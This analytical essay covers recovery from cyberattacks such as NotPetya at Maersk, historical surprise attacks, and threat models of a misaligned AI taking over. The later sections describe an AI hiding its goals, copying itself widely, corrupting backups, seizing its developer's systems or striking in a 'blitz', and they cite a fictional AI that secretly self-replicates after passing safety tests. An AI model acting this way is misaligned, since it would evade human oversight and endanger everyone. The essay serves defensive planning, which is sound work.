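NotPetya infected 55,000 of Maersk's PCs and 7,000 of its servers within seven minutes, according to Computer Weekly. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), Adam Banks, who led the response, recalls that shutting down the network took six to eight hours. By then, only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

Maersk also lost its *Active Directory*, the Microsoft system that records who may log in to which computers. Copies in many offices were normally online, and the malware destroyed every one it reached. The copy in Lagos survived because a power cut had disconnected it. An administrator removed the hard drive, and the company sent a jet to collect it.

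Banks estimates that this copy saved up to four weeks. Andy Powell, later Maersk's security chief, calls the copy the only reason the company could recover, in Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. Banks's estimate seems more plausible, because staff could presumably have rebuilt the directory by hand. But four more weeks would have been very costly. Maersk's chairman said it took ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, according to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*, and without the Lagos copy the recovery could have taken 38 days.

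Suppose 100 offices each have a copy of the directory, and each office is accidentally offline 0.5 percent of the time. The chance that at least one copy is offline when the malware arrives is only 39 percent. Deliberately keeping one copy offline would raise that chance to nearly 100 percent at little cost.

Maersk's repair time depends on what counts as repaired. Maersk took nine days to restore the directory, which Powell called too slow in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*. According to Banks, the business wasn't fully back online for three months. If such an attack followed every three years of normal operation, availability would be 99 percent if repair took ten days and 92 percent if it took 90.

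Neither figure includes the work that Maersk did without computers. Ti Insight reports the chairman's claim that volume fell by only 20 percent because staff handled the rest manually. Over ten days, that would equal two full days of lost business. The chairman was praising his own company's recovery, but his claim suggests that manual work can greatly reduce the harm while repairs continue.

AI could have sped up some of Maersk's repairs, such as designing and testing a new Windows setup, which is mostly software work. In the Hugging Face investigation, an AI model finished days of analysis in hours, which is evidence that AI can speed up one part of recovery. But Maersk also needed USB sticks to carry the new setup to its offices, and shops didn't have enough. Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte sent the software over their own networks to local offices, where people copied it onto sticks, a step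 AI would have done little to speed up.

### Preparing to restore

The Ukrainian and Maersk cases support five kinds of preparation:

| Preparation | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Offline backups | Malware on the network can't reach them |
| Isolated segments | A break-in at one workstation can open only some of the breakers |
| Manual fallback | Crews restore basic service before they repair the computers |
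| Spare equipment | Staff can replace devices whose software the attacker has overwritten |
| Rehearsed restoration | Staff know how to cut remote access and what to restore first |

SANS and E-ISAC recommend versions of all five. They also suggest that power companies arrange help from their peers and plan to run parts of the grid as separate islands if they can't restore it all at once.

An organization may have all these preparations and still find that they don't work together. Maersk had backups of many systems, but the index that listed them was on an infected server. If a hospital's recovery depends on five preparations, each with an independent 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all five work is only 59 percent. If rehearsals raise each one's chance to 99 percent, the chance that all five work rises to 95 percent.

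Surveys limited to whether organizations have backups would therefore overstate how ready they are. It would be more useful to know how many have rebuilt their login system from an offline copy in the past year, how long it took, and whether they could do it without their usual phones and email. AI could reduce the work of testing by restoring a backup every night on isolated machines and checking that the programs run. Staff would still have to practice the manual work, especially if automation means they rarely do it otherwise.

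### An attacker that strikes during repairs

The availability formula assumes the attacker waits for repairs to finish. A persistent AI might strike again while the hospital is rebuilding. Suppose attacks arrive at random at an average rate λ, every attack succeeds, and any attack during a repair forces staff to start over. If an uninterrupted repair takes time r, the average repair takes (e^(λr) − 1)/λ, and availability becomes e^(−λr).

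| Average time between attacks | Attacker waits; 10-day repair | Attacks restart a 10-day repair | Attacks restart a 5-day repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 91% | 90% | 95% |
| 10 days | 50% | 37% | 61% |
| 2 days | 17% | 0.7% | 8% |

If AI speeds up attacks and repairs by the same factor, such as ten, λr (the attack rate times the repair time) still doesn't change. But when attacks are frequent, the hospital is down almost all the time.

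Rebuilding in stages can be much faster. With an attack every two days on average, a ten-day repair that restarts after each attack would take about 295 days. If staff divide the repair into ten one-day stages and can secure each stage when they finish it, an attack undoes only the current stage, and the average falls to 13 days. This is a strong argument for isolated segments, provided the attacker can't get back into the finished ones. Staff therefore have to find out how the attacker got in and close that route. While helping Maersk restore its systems, Deloitte also studied the malware to stop it from reinfecting them, according to Deloitte's *UK Impact Report*.

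An attacker can also corrupt the backups before it strikes. If the hospital keeps 90 days of backups and the attacker has been inside for 180, every copy may contain the attacker's software, including the offline ones. Staff could install clean programs from protected originals and restore only the data, much as Maersk used a new Windows setup instead of trying to clean its infected machines. But the attacker could have changed the data too. An AI that altered five allergy records a day would have changed 900 after 180 days, and staff might not know which versions to trust, even though the hospital would count as working the whole time under the availability formula.

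Many victims may also need the same helpers at once. About 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined Maersk's staff, and Banks borrowed cloud engineers from companies that NotPetya hadn't hit. Suppose a recovery firm can rebuild ten hospitals at a time, and each takes ten days. If an attacker hits ten hospitals, they are all back in ten days. If it hits 200 at once, the average hospital waits 105 days and the last ones wait 200. AI agents could relieve a shortage of experts, because a firm can run more copies of them, but it would still need enough technicians and spare parts.

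Services may also need each other to recover. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) notes that repair crews need quick access to damaged sites, emergency communications and supplies. Lohn describes an attacker that strikes a police station, a dam, the power grid and a fire department at once to improve its chances of compromising at least one. If several of those attacks succeeded, each outage could lengthen the others.

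### Harm that repairs can't reverse

A hospital that loses power for six hours in a year still has 99.93 percent availability, but restoring the power doesn't undo the death of a patient who died during the outage. Shorter outages should mean fewer deaths, but a change to an infusion pump's dose could kill someone before anyone noticed it. The hospital also can't take back stolen records. If a misaligned AI has used the hospital's computers to copy itself elsewhere, rebuilding them doesn't remove the other copies.

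A released pathogen would be worse, because it would keep spreading even after defenders had restored every computer. Vaccines and treatment could limit the outbreak, but the deaths it had already caused would be irreversible. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

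Defenders therefore still need near-complete protection wherever a single successful attack could cause this kind of harm. Recovery reduces the number of such places. If the two sides were equal, defenders in the earlier chokepoint model could fully protect only one, so there would have to be very few.

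## Surprise attacks on several fronts in military history

Recovery also decided the outcome of the four surprise attacks below, in which the defenders had spread their forces over a long front or many bases. Germany exploited this by concentrating on one stretch of the line, while the other three attackers struck many places at nearly the same time.

| Attack | Main force | Where it struck | First result | Later outcome |
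|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, May 1940 | 7 of its 10 armored divisions | One stretch of the Meuse river | Reached the English Channel in ten days | France gave up after six weeks; Germany lost the war in 1945 |
| Japan, December 1941 | Six aircraft carriers and about a fifth of its army divisions | Hawaii, Southeast Asia and several islands | Crippled a fleet and conquered a region | Lost four carriers within six months and the war in 1945 |
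| Tet, January 1968 | About 84,000 troops | More than 100 cities and towns | Held most targets for days at most | Lost the battles; won the war in 1975 |
| Ukraine, June 2025 | 117 drones | Four air bases | Destroyed about a dozen aircraft | Russia's air attacks continued |

### Through the Ardennes

In May 1940, Germany had fewer tanks than France and its allies, and it didn't have more soldiers. The French expected the main attack to come through Belgium, north of the Maginot Line, and moved their best mobile forces there when the fighting began on May 10. German troops did attack in Belgium and the Netherlands, which seemed to confirm what the French expected. But most of the German armor was driving through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills farther south. It crossed the Meuse around Sedan on May 13, against defenders who were mostly older reservists.

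French pilots had seen long columns of vehicles in the Ardennes, but their commanders thought these were part of a secondary attack. Once the Germans crossed the Meuse, France had little left to stop them, because the commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, had sent much of his reserve to the Netherlands. When Winston Churchill asked him on May 16, 1940, where the strategic reserve was, Gamelin replied that there was none.

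Faster communications would have helped France, since Gamelin's headquarters had no radio. But his best divisions would still have had to travel back from Belgium, with German troops already behind them.

### Across the Pacific

On December 7 and 8, 1941, Japan attacked Hawaii, Malaya, Thailand, the Philippines, Hong Kong, Guam and Wake Island within about half a day. At Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, Japan lost 29 of its roughly 350 aircraft, and the attack killed about 2,400 Americans and hit all eight battleships in the harbor.

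American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and on November 27, 1941, the US Navy sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning" that named targets in Southeast Asia but not Hawaii. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching planes, but an officer assumed they were American bombers due to arrive.

Commanders in the Philippines had a much clearer warning. They learned about Pearl Harbor roughly nine hours before Japanese planes reached their main bomber base, but still lost about half of their heavy bombers there. The bombers had taken off that morning for safety, but they were back on the ground to load fuel and bombs when the attack came. Even defenders who know an attack is coming can't stay fully ready for long, so an attacker that chooses when to strike keeps some of its advantage.

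By May 1942, Japan had conquered Malaya, Singapore, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. Its leaders hoped the United States would accept these conquests in a negotiated peace. Instead, the attack on Pearl Harbor united Americans behind the war. It also missed the American aircraft carriers, which were at sea, and left the harbor's fuel tanks and repair yards intact. Six of the eight battleships there eventually returned to service, and American factories were beyond Japan's reach.

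### The Tet Offensive

North Vietnam and its southern allies, the Viet Cong, planned their 1968 offensive for Tet, the lunar New Year, when many South Vietnamese soldiers would be home on leave. *The Tet Offensive* (2024) describes how attacks on remote border areas first drew American troops away from the cities. By the end of January, more than half of US combat battalions were in the northernmost of South Vietnam's four military zones.

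The main offensive began on January 31. Traas (2017), in *Turning Point, 1967–1968*, a US Army history, counts attacks on 36 of 44 provincial capitals, 5 of 6 autonomous cities and 64 of 242 district towns. An even split of the 84,000 attackers would have put about 800 soldiers at each target. By Traas's figures for the previous October, the United States, South Vietnam and their allies had about 1.15 million military personnel in the country, almost 14 times the number of attackers, though many worked in support roles.

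Such a thin attack could succeed only if the defense collapsed. According to *The Tet Offensive*, the plan assumed that the South Vietnamese army wouldn't fight, that civilians would rise against their government, and that both would turn on the Americans. None of this happened. The defenders retook most places within days, although retaking Hue took more than three weeks.

The US military estimated that about 45,000 communist fighters were killed in the first months of 1968, though historians dispute the figure. By the end of March, more than 3,600 American and 7,600 South Vietnamese soldiers had died. But Traas notes that reinforcements from the north more than made up for the communist losses. Communist strength in South Vietnam grew from 224,000 in January to about 253,000 in September.

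The political effect was very different. In November 1967, the American commander, William Westmoreland, had told the public that the enemy was certainly losing. After Tet, many Americans no longer believed such claims. On March 31, President Lyndon Johnson announced a partial halt to the bombing of North Vietnam and said he would not run for reelection. American troops left in 1973, and North Vietnam won the war two years later.

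It is unclear how much of this effect was intended. One North Vietnamese general later called it a lucky accident, but another listed breaking America's will among the offensive's goals.

### Drones at Russian air bases

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones launched from trucks inside Russia. The Security Service of Ukraine reports in *June 1, 2025* that 117 drones struck four bases at the same time, after more than a year and a half of secret preparation. Russia knew its bombers were targets because Ukraine had attacked their bases before, but no specific warning of this operation has become public.

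Estimates of the damage vary widely:

| Who made the estimate | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's security service | 41 | 41 |
| Analysts using satellite images and drone footage | Up to 23 | 15 |
| US officials | Up to 20 | About 10 |
| Russian government | Some | None |

The analysts' figures come from The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*, and the US officials' figures come from Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). Russia's denial, reported in Reuters' *Russia Says It Will Repair Bombers Damaged by Ukraine's Drones* (2025), is hard to believe. TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) describes burn marks at one base consistent with the destruction of five aircraft, and wreckage Russia was already clearing away.

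A later assessment, *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025), puts the likely losses at 11 bombers and one cargo plane. All the aircraft confirmed as destroyed were at two of the four bases, so the simultaneous strikes didn't succeed everywhere. The exchange still strongly favored Ukraine, which used about ten drones for each aircraft destroyed.

Seven of the bombers were Tu-95MSs, about 13 percent of the estimated 52 in service. Russia no longer builds them, so it can't easily replace them. But it still had enough bombers, missiles and drones to keep attacking Ukrainian cities in the following months.

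### Lost signals and disbelief

Historians have two main explanations for why defenders miss attacks like these. According to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), Wohlstetter, a RAND researcher, studied Pearl Harbor and concluded that the Americans hadn't picked out the *signals* of the attack from the *noise*. Signals are evidence that points to the real attack, and noise is everything else, including evidence that points to other attacks. The signals are easier to pick out afterward, as they were with September 11.

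By contrast, Betts argues in *Surprise Attack* that intelligence services usually give warning, and that surprise succeeds because political leaders don't believe the warnings. His cases include Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts.

The two explanations are compatible. Wohlstetter herself wrote that the problem of warning is "inseparable from the problem of decision" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). In his foreword to her book, the economist Thomas Schelling added that people often fail to act until they are sure, and by then it is usually too late.

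A numerical example shows how noise and reluctance to act combine. Suppose attackers strike the town's water utility on one day in 1,000. Its warning system raises an alarm on 90 percent of days with an attack and 5 percent of days without one. After an alarm, the chance of an attack is only about 1.8 percent. If better analysis cuts false alarms to 0.5 percent of days without an attack, that chance rises to about 15 percent.

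Suppose disconnecting the pumps from the internet for a day costs $20,000 and prevents $1 million in damage if an attack comes. Disconnecting them is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 2 percent. The better analysis therefore turns an alarm that wasn't quite worth acting on into one that clearly was. But a manager who waits until an attack is more likely than not will leave the pumps connected with either analysis.

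### What faster analysis could have changed

The Americans had plenty of evidence before Tet. The CIA's *The Intelligence Background of the Current Communist Offensive* (1968) reports that signs of a widespread offensive around Tet had been building for weeks, though they were thinner around Saigon. The agency wrote this two weeks after the attacks and had reason to defend its record, but a separate CIA summary quotes warnings dated January 20, 27 and 28, the last of which referred to evidence of widespread, coordinated attacks.

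On January 30, some communist units attacked a day early because of a mix-up over the date. They entered eight major cities, yet many in Saigon still thought these attacks were a diversion from Khe Sanh, a remote base where Westmoreland expected the main battle.

AI could have helped with some of the defenders' problems but not others:

| Problem before Tet | Would faster analysis have helped? |
|---|---|
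| Analysts had too many conflicting reports | Yes, this is where it would help most |
| Intelligence agencies rarely shared information | Only if they had agreed to share |
| Official counts understated enemy strength | Not if the AI relied on the same counts |
| Commanders thought a nationwide attack was impossible | Only if they had trusted the AI over their own judgment |
| South Vietnam's president feared that canceling the holiday truce would hurt morale | No |

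Disbelief may have been the hardest of these to overcome. Westmoreland's intelligence officer later said that even if he had known the exact plan, he probably couldn't have convinced anyone. Westmoreland's staff had seen captured documents that outlined the plan, but dismissed them as a trick.

Warning is also a matter of degree, as Ikani argues in *Beyond the Binary*. In the port city of Qui Nhon, South Vietnamese forces captured several Viet Cong organizers before the attack, along with tapes meant for broadcast from the local radio station. The province chief imposed a curfew, but two Viet Cong battalions still slipped in and briefly held the station.

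AI would speed up the attackers too. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who can raise the alarm or wait for better evidence. Before Tet, the attackers received their orders 24 to 72 hours in advance, which gave analysts some time to intercept the orders. Copies of a misaligned AI could receive their orders a second before the attack, and would be less likely to get the date wrong. Defenders would then have to detect the preparations rather than the orders.

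North Vietnam's preparations were hard to hide completely. Almost 35,000 soldiers traveled south in the two months before Tet, about three times the usual number. Ukraine spent longer preparing a much smaller operation, and Russia did not stop it. An AI that spent months quietly breaking into computer systems might leave even fewer signs.

### What surprise left undecided

Germany was the only one of the four to defeat an opponent within weeks. Several differences help explain why:

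- **Reserves:** France had almost none near the breakthrough. Before Tet, the American commander around Saigon had moved some units back toward the city as a precaution, and five US battalions were in or near it by the end of the first day.
- **Depth:** German tanks could drive to the coast and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. Japan couldn't reach the American mainland in force, and Ukraine's drones could hit only a fraction of Russia's aircraft.
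- **Recovery time:** France had weeks to replace its losses, while the United States had years.
- **Political effect:** The French government asked for an armistice instead of continuing the war from its colonies. Pearl Harbor made the United States more determined to fight, and Tet made it less so.

Germany's success was also incomplete. Britain evacuated about 338,000 Allied soldiers from Dunkirk, and the English Channel gave it the depth that France lacked.

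The best evidence that reserves matter comes from December 1944, when Germany surprised the Allies in the Ardennes a second time. This time the Allies rushed in two airborne divisions from their reserve and turned another army north to counterattack. They had regained the lost ground by the end of January. The comparison is imperfect because Germany was much weaker by then and short of fuel, and the Allies controlled the air in clear weather.

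A mobile reserve reduces the coverage burden because defenders in each place need only enough force to hold out until help arrives, not enough to win alone. As in the town, AI agents could provide that help only by prior agreement. A reserve can't help everywhere at once, which is a reason to attack many places simultaneously. At Tet, the attackers' advantage from doing this faded within days because they were spread too thin to hold what they had taken.

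Reserves help much less when the attacker wants to destroy something rather than hold it. Russian reinforcements could not have saved a bomber that was already burning. Like the Tet attackers, a misaligned AI that sought lasting control would have to keep defenders from retaking what it seized. An AI that destroyed the defenders' ability to recover could avoid that problem.

Tet's political success may also be a poor guide to an AI takeover. The United States could leave Vietnam and remain secure at home. People facing an AI that wanted to control them permanently would have nowhere to withdraw to, so they would have more reason to keep fighting, although some might surrender if they thought resistance was hopeless.

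### Attacks that defenders saw coming

These four attacks are famous because they achieved surprise, so they can't show how often surprise attacks succeed. According to a podcast page from the U.S. Army War College, thwarted attacks are far more numerous but attract less attention. An attacker that gives up after its target goes on alert may leave almost no record.

Midway is a well-known exception. In June 1942, Japan tried to surprise the American fleet near this Pacific island, but American codebreakers had learned where and roughly when the attack would come. Three American carriers were waiting. They sank four of the six carriers that had attacked Pearl Harbor and lost one of their own.

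A smaller case comes from Vietnam. According to *Staying the Course*, another US Army history, American helicopter crews came across a North Vietnamese division commander and several of his senior staff in December 1967 and killed them. The group was carrying plans for an attack on an American base called Landing Zone Ross. The American general in charge reinforced Ross and a smaller base nearby.

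The expected date, around December 23, passed without an attack, and intelligence analysts concluded that the enemy had probably canceled it. The general kept his troops ready anyway because he thought the North Vietnamese were desperate to regain the valley for its rice. They attacked on January 3 and lost 309 soldiers at the two bases, while the Americans lost 18. The North Vietnamese regional commander had wanted to call off the attack, but his superiors had ordered it, so he had lost much of the attacker's usual initiative.

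Later attacks in 1968 also went worse for the attackers. In May, the defenders anticipated some of the attacks, and near Pleiku and Kontum they struck first and forced the attackers to cancel their plans. By August, the attackers were mostly raiding remote outposts and shelling towns instead of assaulting major cities. Better warning was only part of the reason, because losses from the earlier fighting had also weakened the attackers.

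The success at Ross didn't help the Americans foresee Tet four weeks later. At Ross they had a captured plan for an attack on one area and a general who took it seriously even when his analysts doubted it. To prepare for Tet, they would have had to believe that the enemy could attack more than a hundred cities and towns at once.

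## Takeover scenarios and government exercises

To take over, a misaligned AI would have to hold what it seized, which the Tet attackers couldn't do. How many systems that involves depends on the route. The requirements in this table come from reasoning, since there are no real cases:

| Route | What the AI would need | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Broad disruption of infrastructure | Failures in thousands of power, water and communications systems | Until people could no longer organize repairs |
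| Mass replication | Enough computers to keep some copies running | Indefinitely, through every search |
| Its developer's own computers | Control of one company's systems, and of what the staff see | Until it had copies elsewhere or had shaped the next model |
| Military command | Obedience from a few organizations | Until nobody could countermand its orders |
| A pathogen | One outbreak that defenders fail to contain | Years afterward, without human workers |

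Disrupting infrastructure takes many successful attacks, and repairs would keep undoing the damage. Disruption also wouldn't put the AI in charge of anything, and a long blackout could shut down the computers it runs on.

An AI that copies itself to many systems needs only a few copies to survive. Suppose it has copied itself to 10,000 computers, and defenders have an independent 99.9 percent chance of finding each copy. At least one copy will almost certainly survive. But to control a country, a few copies hiding on ordinary computers would have to gather much more computing power without anyone noticing.

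The other routes need fewer successes. A misaligned AI at its developer would start inside the systems it had to control, and might already be writing the code or sorting the security alerts. A military has few top commanders, but thousands of people carry out their orders and some might refuse. A pathogen could cause deaths that no recovery plan can reverse. But people run the power stations and chip factories that an AI depends on, so unless machines could replace those workers, the AI might kill millions without gaining control.

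A misaligned AI may also not need to seize important systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, expects people to hand them over willingly. According to MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025), people will probably then miss any brief chance to take them back. Stronger security wouldn't prevent this. Defenders would need to refuse some useful offers or keep a way to withdraw control later.

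### Gradual and sudden attempts

Otto Barten and Sammy Martin describe two kinds of takeover in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*. In the gradual kind, companies and perhaps governments come to depend on an AI that hides its goals. The AI gains influence over factories and other physical resources, and attacks once it is strong enough to overcome resistance quickly. In the sudden kind, which they call a "blitz", an AI attacks during its development or shortly afterward. Such an AI might be superhuman at hacking but poor at long-range strategy, so it would try to cause chaos, survive, and then pay or blackmail people to work for it.

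An AI in the gradual scenario can wait for years and choose when to attack. An AI that attacks because its developer is about to delete it has much less control over the timing. It may have to attack before it is ready, which favors the defenders, although they would also have had less time to prepare.

Barten and Martin recommend defense in depth, which they call the "Swiss cheese" model. In their fictional example, an AI called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests, then secretly copies itself and breaks into warehouse control systems. Outside monitors notice unusual network traffic and computing use, and people isolate the AI in time. The example shows how separate observers could catch what a developer missed, but it can't show how often they would, because its writers chose the ending.

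They also give a condition under which such a defense fails, which they call the *single domain theorem*. If an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, then it defeats the whole defense. This is true almost by definition. The real disagreement is over which domains, if any, would be enough. Barten and Martin think an extremely deadly biological weapon plausibly would be, but they call their ratings of the domains speculative, and the judgments in the last column here are no firmer:

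| Domain | Balance now, by their rating | Would winning here be enough alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Strongly favors attackers | For mass death, yes; for control, only if the AI no longer needed human workers |
| Cyber | Moderately favors attackers | Probably not while people can disconnect machines and work by hand |
| Persuading the public | Unclear, perhaps favors attackers | Possibly, if people kept supporting the AI |
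| Persuading individuals | Unclear | Possibly, if they ran an army or an AI company |
| Physical | Depends on the situation | Yes, if the AI had enough weapons or robots to hold what it took |
| Economic | Uncertain | Probably not while governments can still seize its property |

Hacking alone therefore looks insufficient for a takeover today, but it could give an AI access to another domain, such as military command. It would come closer to being enough if people connected more robots and weapons to networks.

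An AI's chance of success depends heavily on how many domains it needs to win. Suppose there are ten domains, winning in each takes five steps, and defenders have an independent 50 percent chance of stopping each step. The AI then has about a 3 percent chance of winning in any given domain. If one domain is enough, its overall chance is 27 percent. If it needs any two, its chance is about 4 percent. Layers within a domain still help in both cases, but the theorem means that defenders can't make up for a weak domain by strengthening the others.

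### Which defenders may act

A hospital's AI can't legally break into a neighbor's server, and AI belonging to more powerful institutions would have limits too. Barten and Martin compare five forms that a defensive AI could take:

| Form | Where it could act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | On its clients' systems | Few legal options anywhere else |
| Police | In its own country | Must wait until the attacker breaks a law |
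| Army | Mostly abroad | Other countries may treat its actions as war |
| Security service | At home or abroad, in secret | Discovery could escalate a conflict |
| Sovereign, with the powers of a state | Wherever the constitution allows | May need a democratic mandate |

If an AI gained power by lawful means, such as persuasion, the police would have no legal grounds to stop it. A misaligned AI's owner might also refuse to shut it down, either seeing no danger or wanting it to take over. A defensive AI with a sovereign's powers could overrule such an owner, but if that AI were misaligned too, it would already have taken over.

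Legislators could loosen these limits in advance. Barten and Martin warn that the looser rules might endanger people or make their lives worse. A narrower permission could carry less risk. For example, it could let a defensive AI disconnect a data center for an hour while a judge reviewed the evidence.

### Copying the attacker's strategy

Byrnes's three doubts about friendly AGIs, mentioned at the start, amount to three requirements that equal capability doesn't guarantee. Defense must not take far more resources than attack, people must trust their AI enough to let it act, and the AI must have enough resources. In a comment on Barten and Martin's post, Seth Herd recommends Byrnes's discussion of nuclear weapons, which Herd considers the biggest risk. These weapons already exist, so an AI wouldn't have to build anything to make them dangerous.

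Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) share the first doubt in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, because they think attack usually takes less coordination and planning than defense. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short essay with a disclaimer that it is not well argued, proposes that defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against, because both have to understand the same systems and look for the same weaknesses. If so, defenders could not rely on weak, safe AI to stop strong, dangerous AI. The essay suggests that general measures such as formal verification may be an exception, because they take very different skills from hacking.

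*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, offers a more hopeful starting point. It supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one to gain similar influence. For example, if a rogue AI earns money by running companies, people can have their own AI run companies too. If the assumption held and people controlled 99 percent of the world's resources, they should keep about 99 percent of the influence.

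Christiano recognizes several exceptions. The assumption requires people to have aligned AI. People may also care less about the distant future than a rogue AI does, which could give the AI a one-time advantage. Some people may also hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seems like a good idea at the time.

Another researcher, Wei Dai, raises a deeper objection in the comments. People make mistakes and may not understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it, so an AI that defers to them would do worse than one that plans freely. Christiano replies that people could give their AI a broad instruction, such as to acquire influence they can use later, and that the AI could identify valuable resources as well as its rivals could. Such an AI could compete well, but its owners would know less about what it was doing, which makes Byrnes's second requirement, trust, much harder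 to meet.

The strategy-stealing assumption, that people can match an AI by copying its strategies, is also a better guide to a long economic contest than to a first strike. If an AI threatens to release a pathogen, people gain little from being able to release one too, because the AI can't catch a disease. They could threaten its computers instead, but only if they knew where all of them were.

### The defenders' best case

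Defenders might still win because they start with far more resources. If an AI escaped from its developer and gained control of 1 percent of the world's AI computing power, defenders with the other 99 percent could run 99 copies of an equally capable model for each of the attacker's. They could also operate openly and use the largest data centers, while the attacker would have to hide and could lose any computer it had hijacked.

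The defenders' legitimacy adds to this lead. Barten and Martin note that defensive AI might have legal access to money, workers and communication channels, along with public credibility and help from the authorities. Banks could freeze accounts, and a government could ask every data center to check its machines. The attacker would have to deceive or pay people to get comparable help.

People also control the physical world for now. They can cut the power to a data center, guard a chip factory and drive to a substation. A rogue AI would need years of electricity, repairs and new chips to keep control, and defenders would have a chance to cut off each of these. Lasting control would probably require one of the long plans described in the first section.

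Historical evidence may also favor defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok uses several kinds of data to argue that new technology seldom shifts the balance much. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, agrees that the offense-defense balance is one of the main questions dividing optimists from pessimists about misaligned AI. But the attackers in such data were people, who needed the same food, air and electricity as their victims.

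This case is strong against an AI that escapes early and alone, but much weaker if defenders already depend on the misaligned model. Suppose 60 percent of the world's AI computing power runs copies of a single model, and all of them are misaligned. The defenders then have the other 40 percent, and the attacker may control some of their security tools. If they have also handed the power grid and factories over to AI, as MIRI expects, they have lost much of their physical control.

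Having several AI developers would reduce that danger, provided their models don't share the same misaligned goals. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which a leading company, OpenBrain, has two rivals only one month behind. A month's lead would matter little in a contest over building factories, but an attack that took hours could be over before the rivals caught up.

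### Equal AIs in unequal positions

A small model can separate these advantages. In it, both sides run the same AI at the same speed, so each side's force is its share of computing power. The defenders know which systems an AI might need for a takeover. As in the earlier chokepoint model, the number of systems they can fully secure is their force divided by the attacker's, but here only the force they are free to use counts.

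| What changes | Force defenders can use | Attacker's force | Systems | Fully secured | Attacker's chance if one is enough | If it needs them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 90 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Equal computing power | 50 | 50 | 5 | 1 | At least 80% | 0% |
| Ten times as many systems | 90 | 10 | 50 | 9 | At least 82% | 0% |
| Defenders may use only a third of their force | 30 | 10 | 5 | 3 | At least 40% | 0% |

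The second-to-last column shows the attacker's chances if it chooses one system at random and sends its whole force there. Making both sides ten times faster or more capable would not change the table.

If the attacker needs only one system, any of the three changes can turn its certain failure into a good chance of success. If it needs every system at once, none of the changes helps, because the defenders can concentrate their whole force on one system and hold it. The result therefore depends on how many systems a takeover is assumed to require. Even if the defenders prevent a takeover this way, they might still suffer a catastrophe, since holding one system could mean losing all the others.

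When an attacker needs only one success, defenders' freedom to act can matter as much as their computing power. Defenders with 99 times the attacker's force but permission to use only 1 percent of it couldn't fully secure even one system.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Government exercises give some idea of what would hold defenders back. The research organization RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. According to Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, the 50 participants included 17 current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts. They played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Each run took two hours and had two turns:

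1. A cyberattack strikes vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible.
2. A week later, the officials learn that the attackers are AI agents under nobody's control. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. Nobody knows what they want.

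The participants' main difficulty was deciding whom to blame. If China had launched the attack, they thought the United States should treat it as an act of war and prepare for a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done so, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. Doing both would be very hard, so a wrong guess could turn a needed partner into an enemy. Delay would also be dangerous. If the number of compromised systems doubled every day, there would be 128 times as many after the week it took to identify the attackers. A week is realistic, since after Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents, the two companies took about that long to work out whose they were.

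Participants also couldn't determine:

- whether more attacks were coming
- which machines they could shut down, or whether the country could carry out such a shutdown at all
- which infrastructure was most at risk and how to disconnect it safely
- how much harm their own emergency measures would do
- what the AI wanted and how to communicate with it

For infrastructure, they fell back on the government's broad list of critical sectors.

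They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. But in every run, some participants argued that defending against AI attacks would probably require AI. If officials disconnected the wrong data centers, they could shut down the AI systems best able to defend against the attack.

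Smith and colleagues report three priorities for preparation:

- **Rapid analysis:** The government needs to study an unfamiliar AI and trace an attack quickly, probably with help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts.
- **Resilient infrastructure:** Essential services need backups and secure communications that would still work after a large attack.
- **A response plan:** Officials need to know in advance how to find compromised systems, including robots, and shut them down.

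Participants in all four runs also wanted a private channel for talking to China about rogue AI, set up before any crisis. They disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue AI. This is weak evidence that an AI would win, because the scenario stipulated that the agents spread around the world. Participants also had to assume that technology was otherwise much as it was in 2025, so they had no defensive AI equal to the attackers'.

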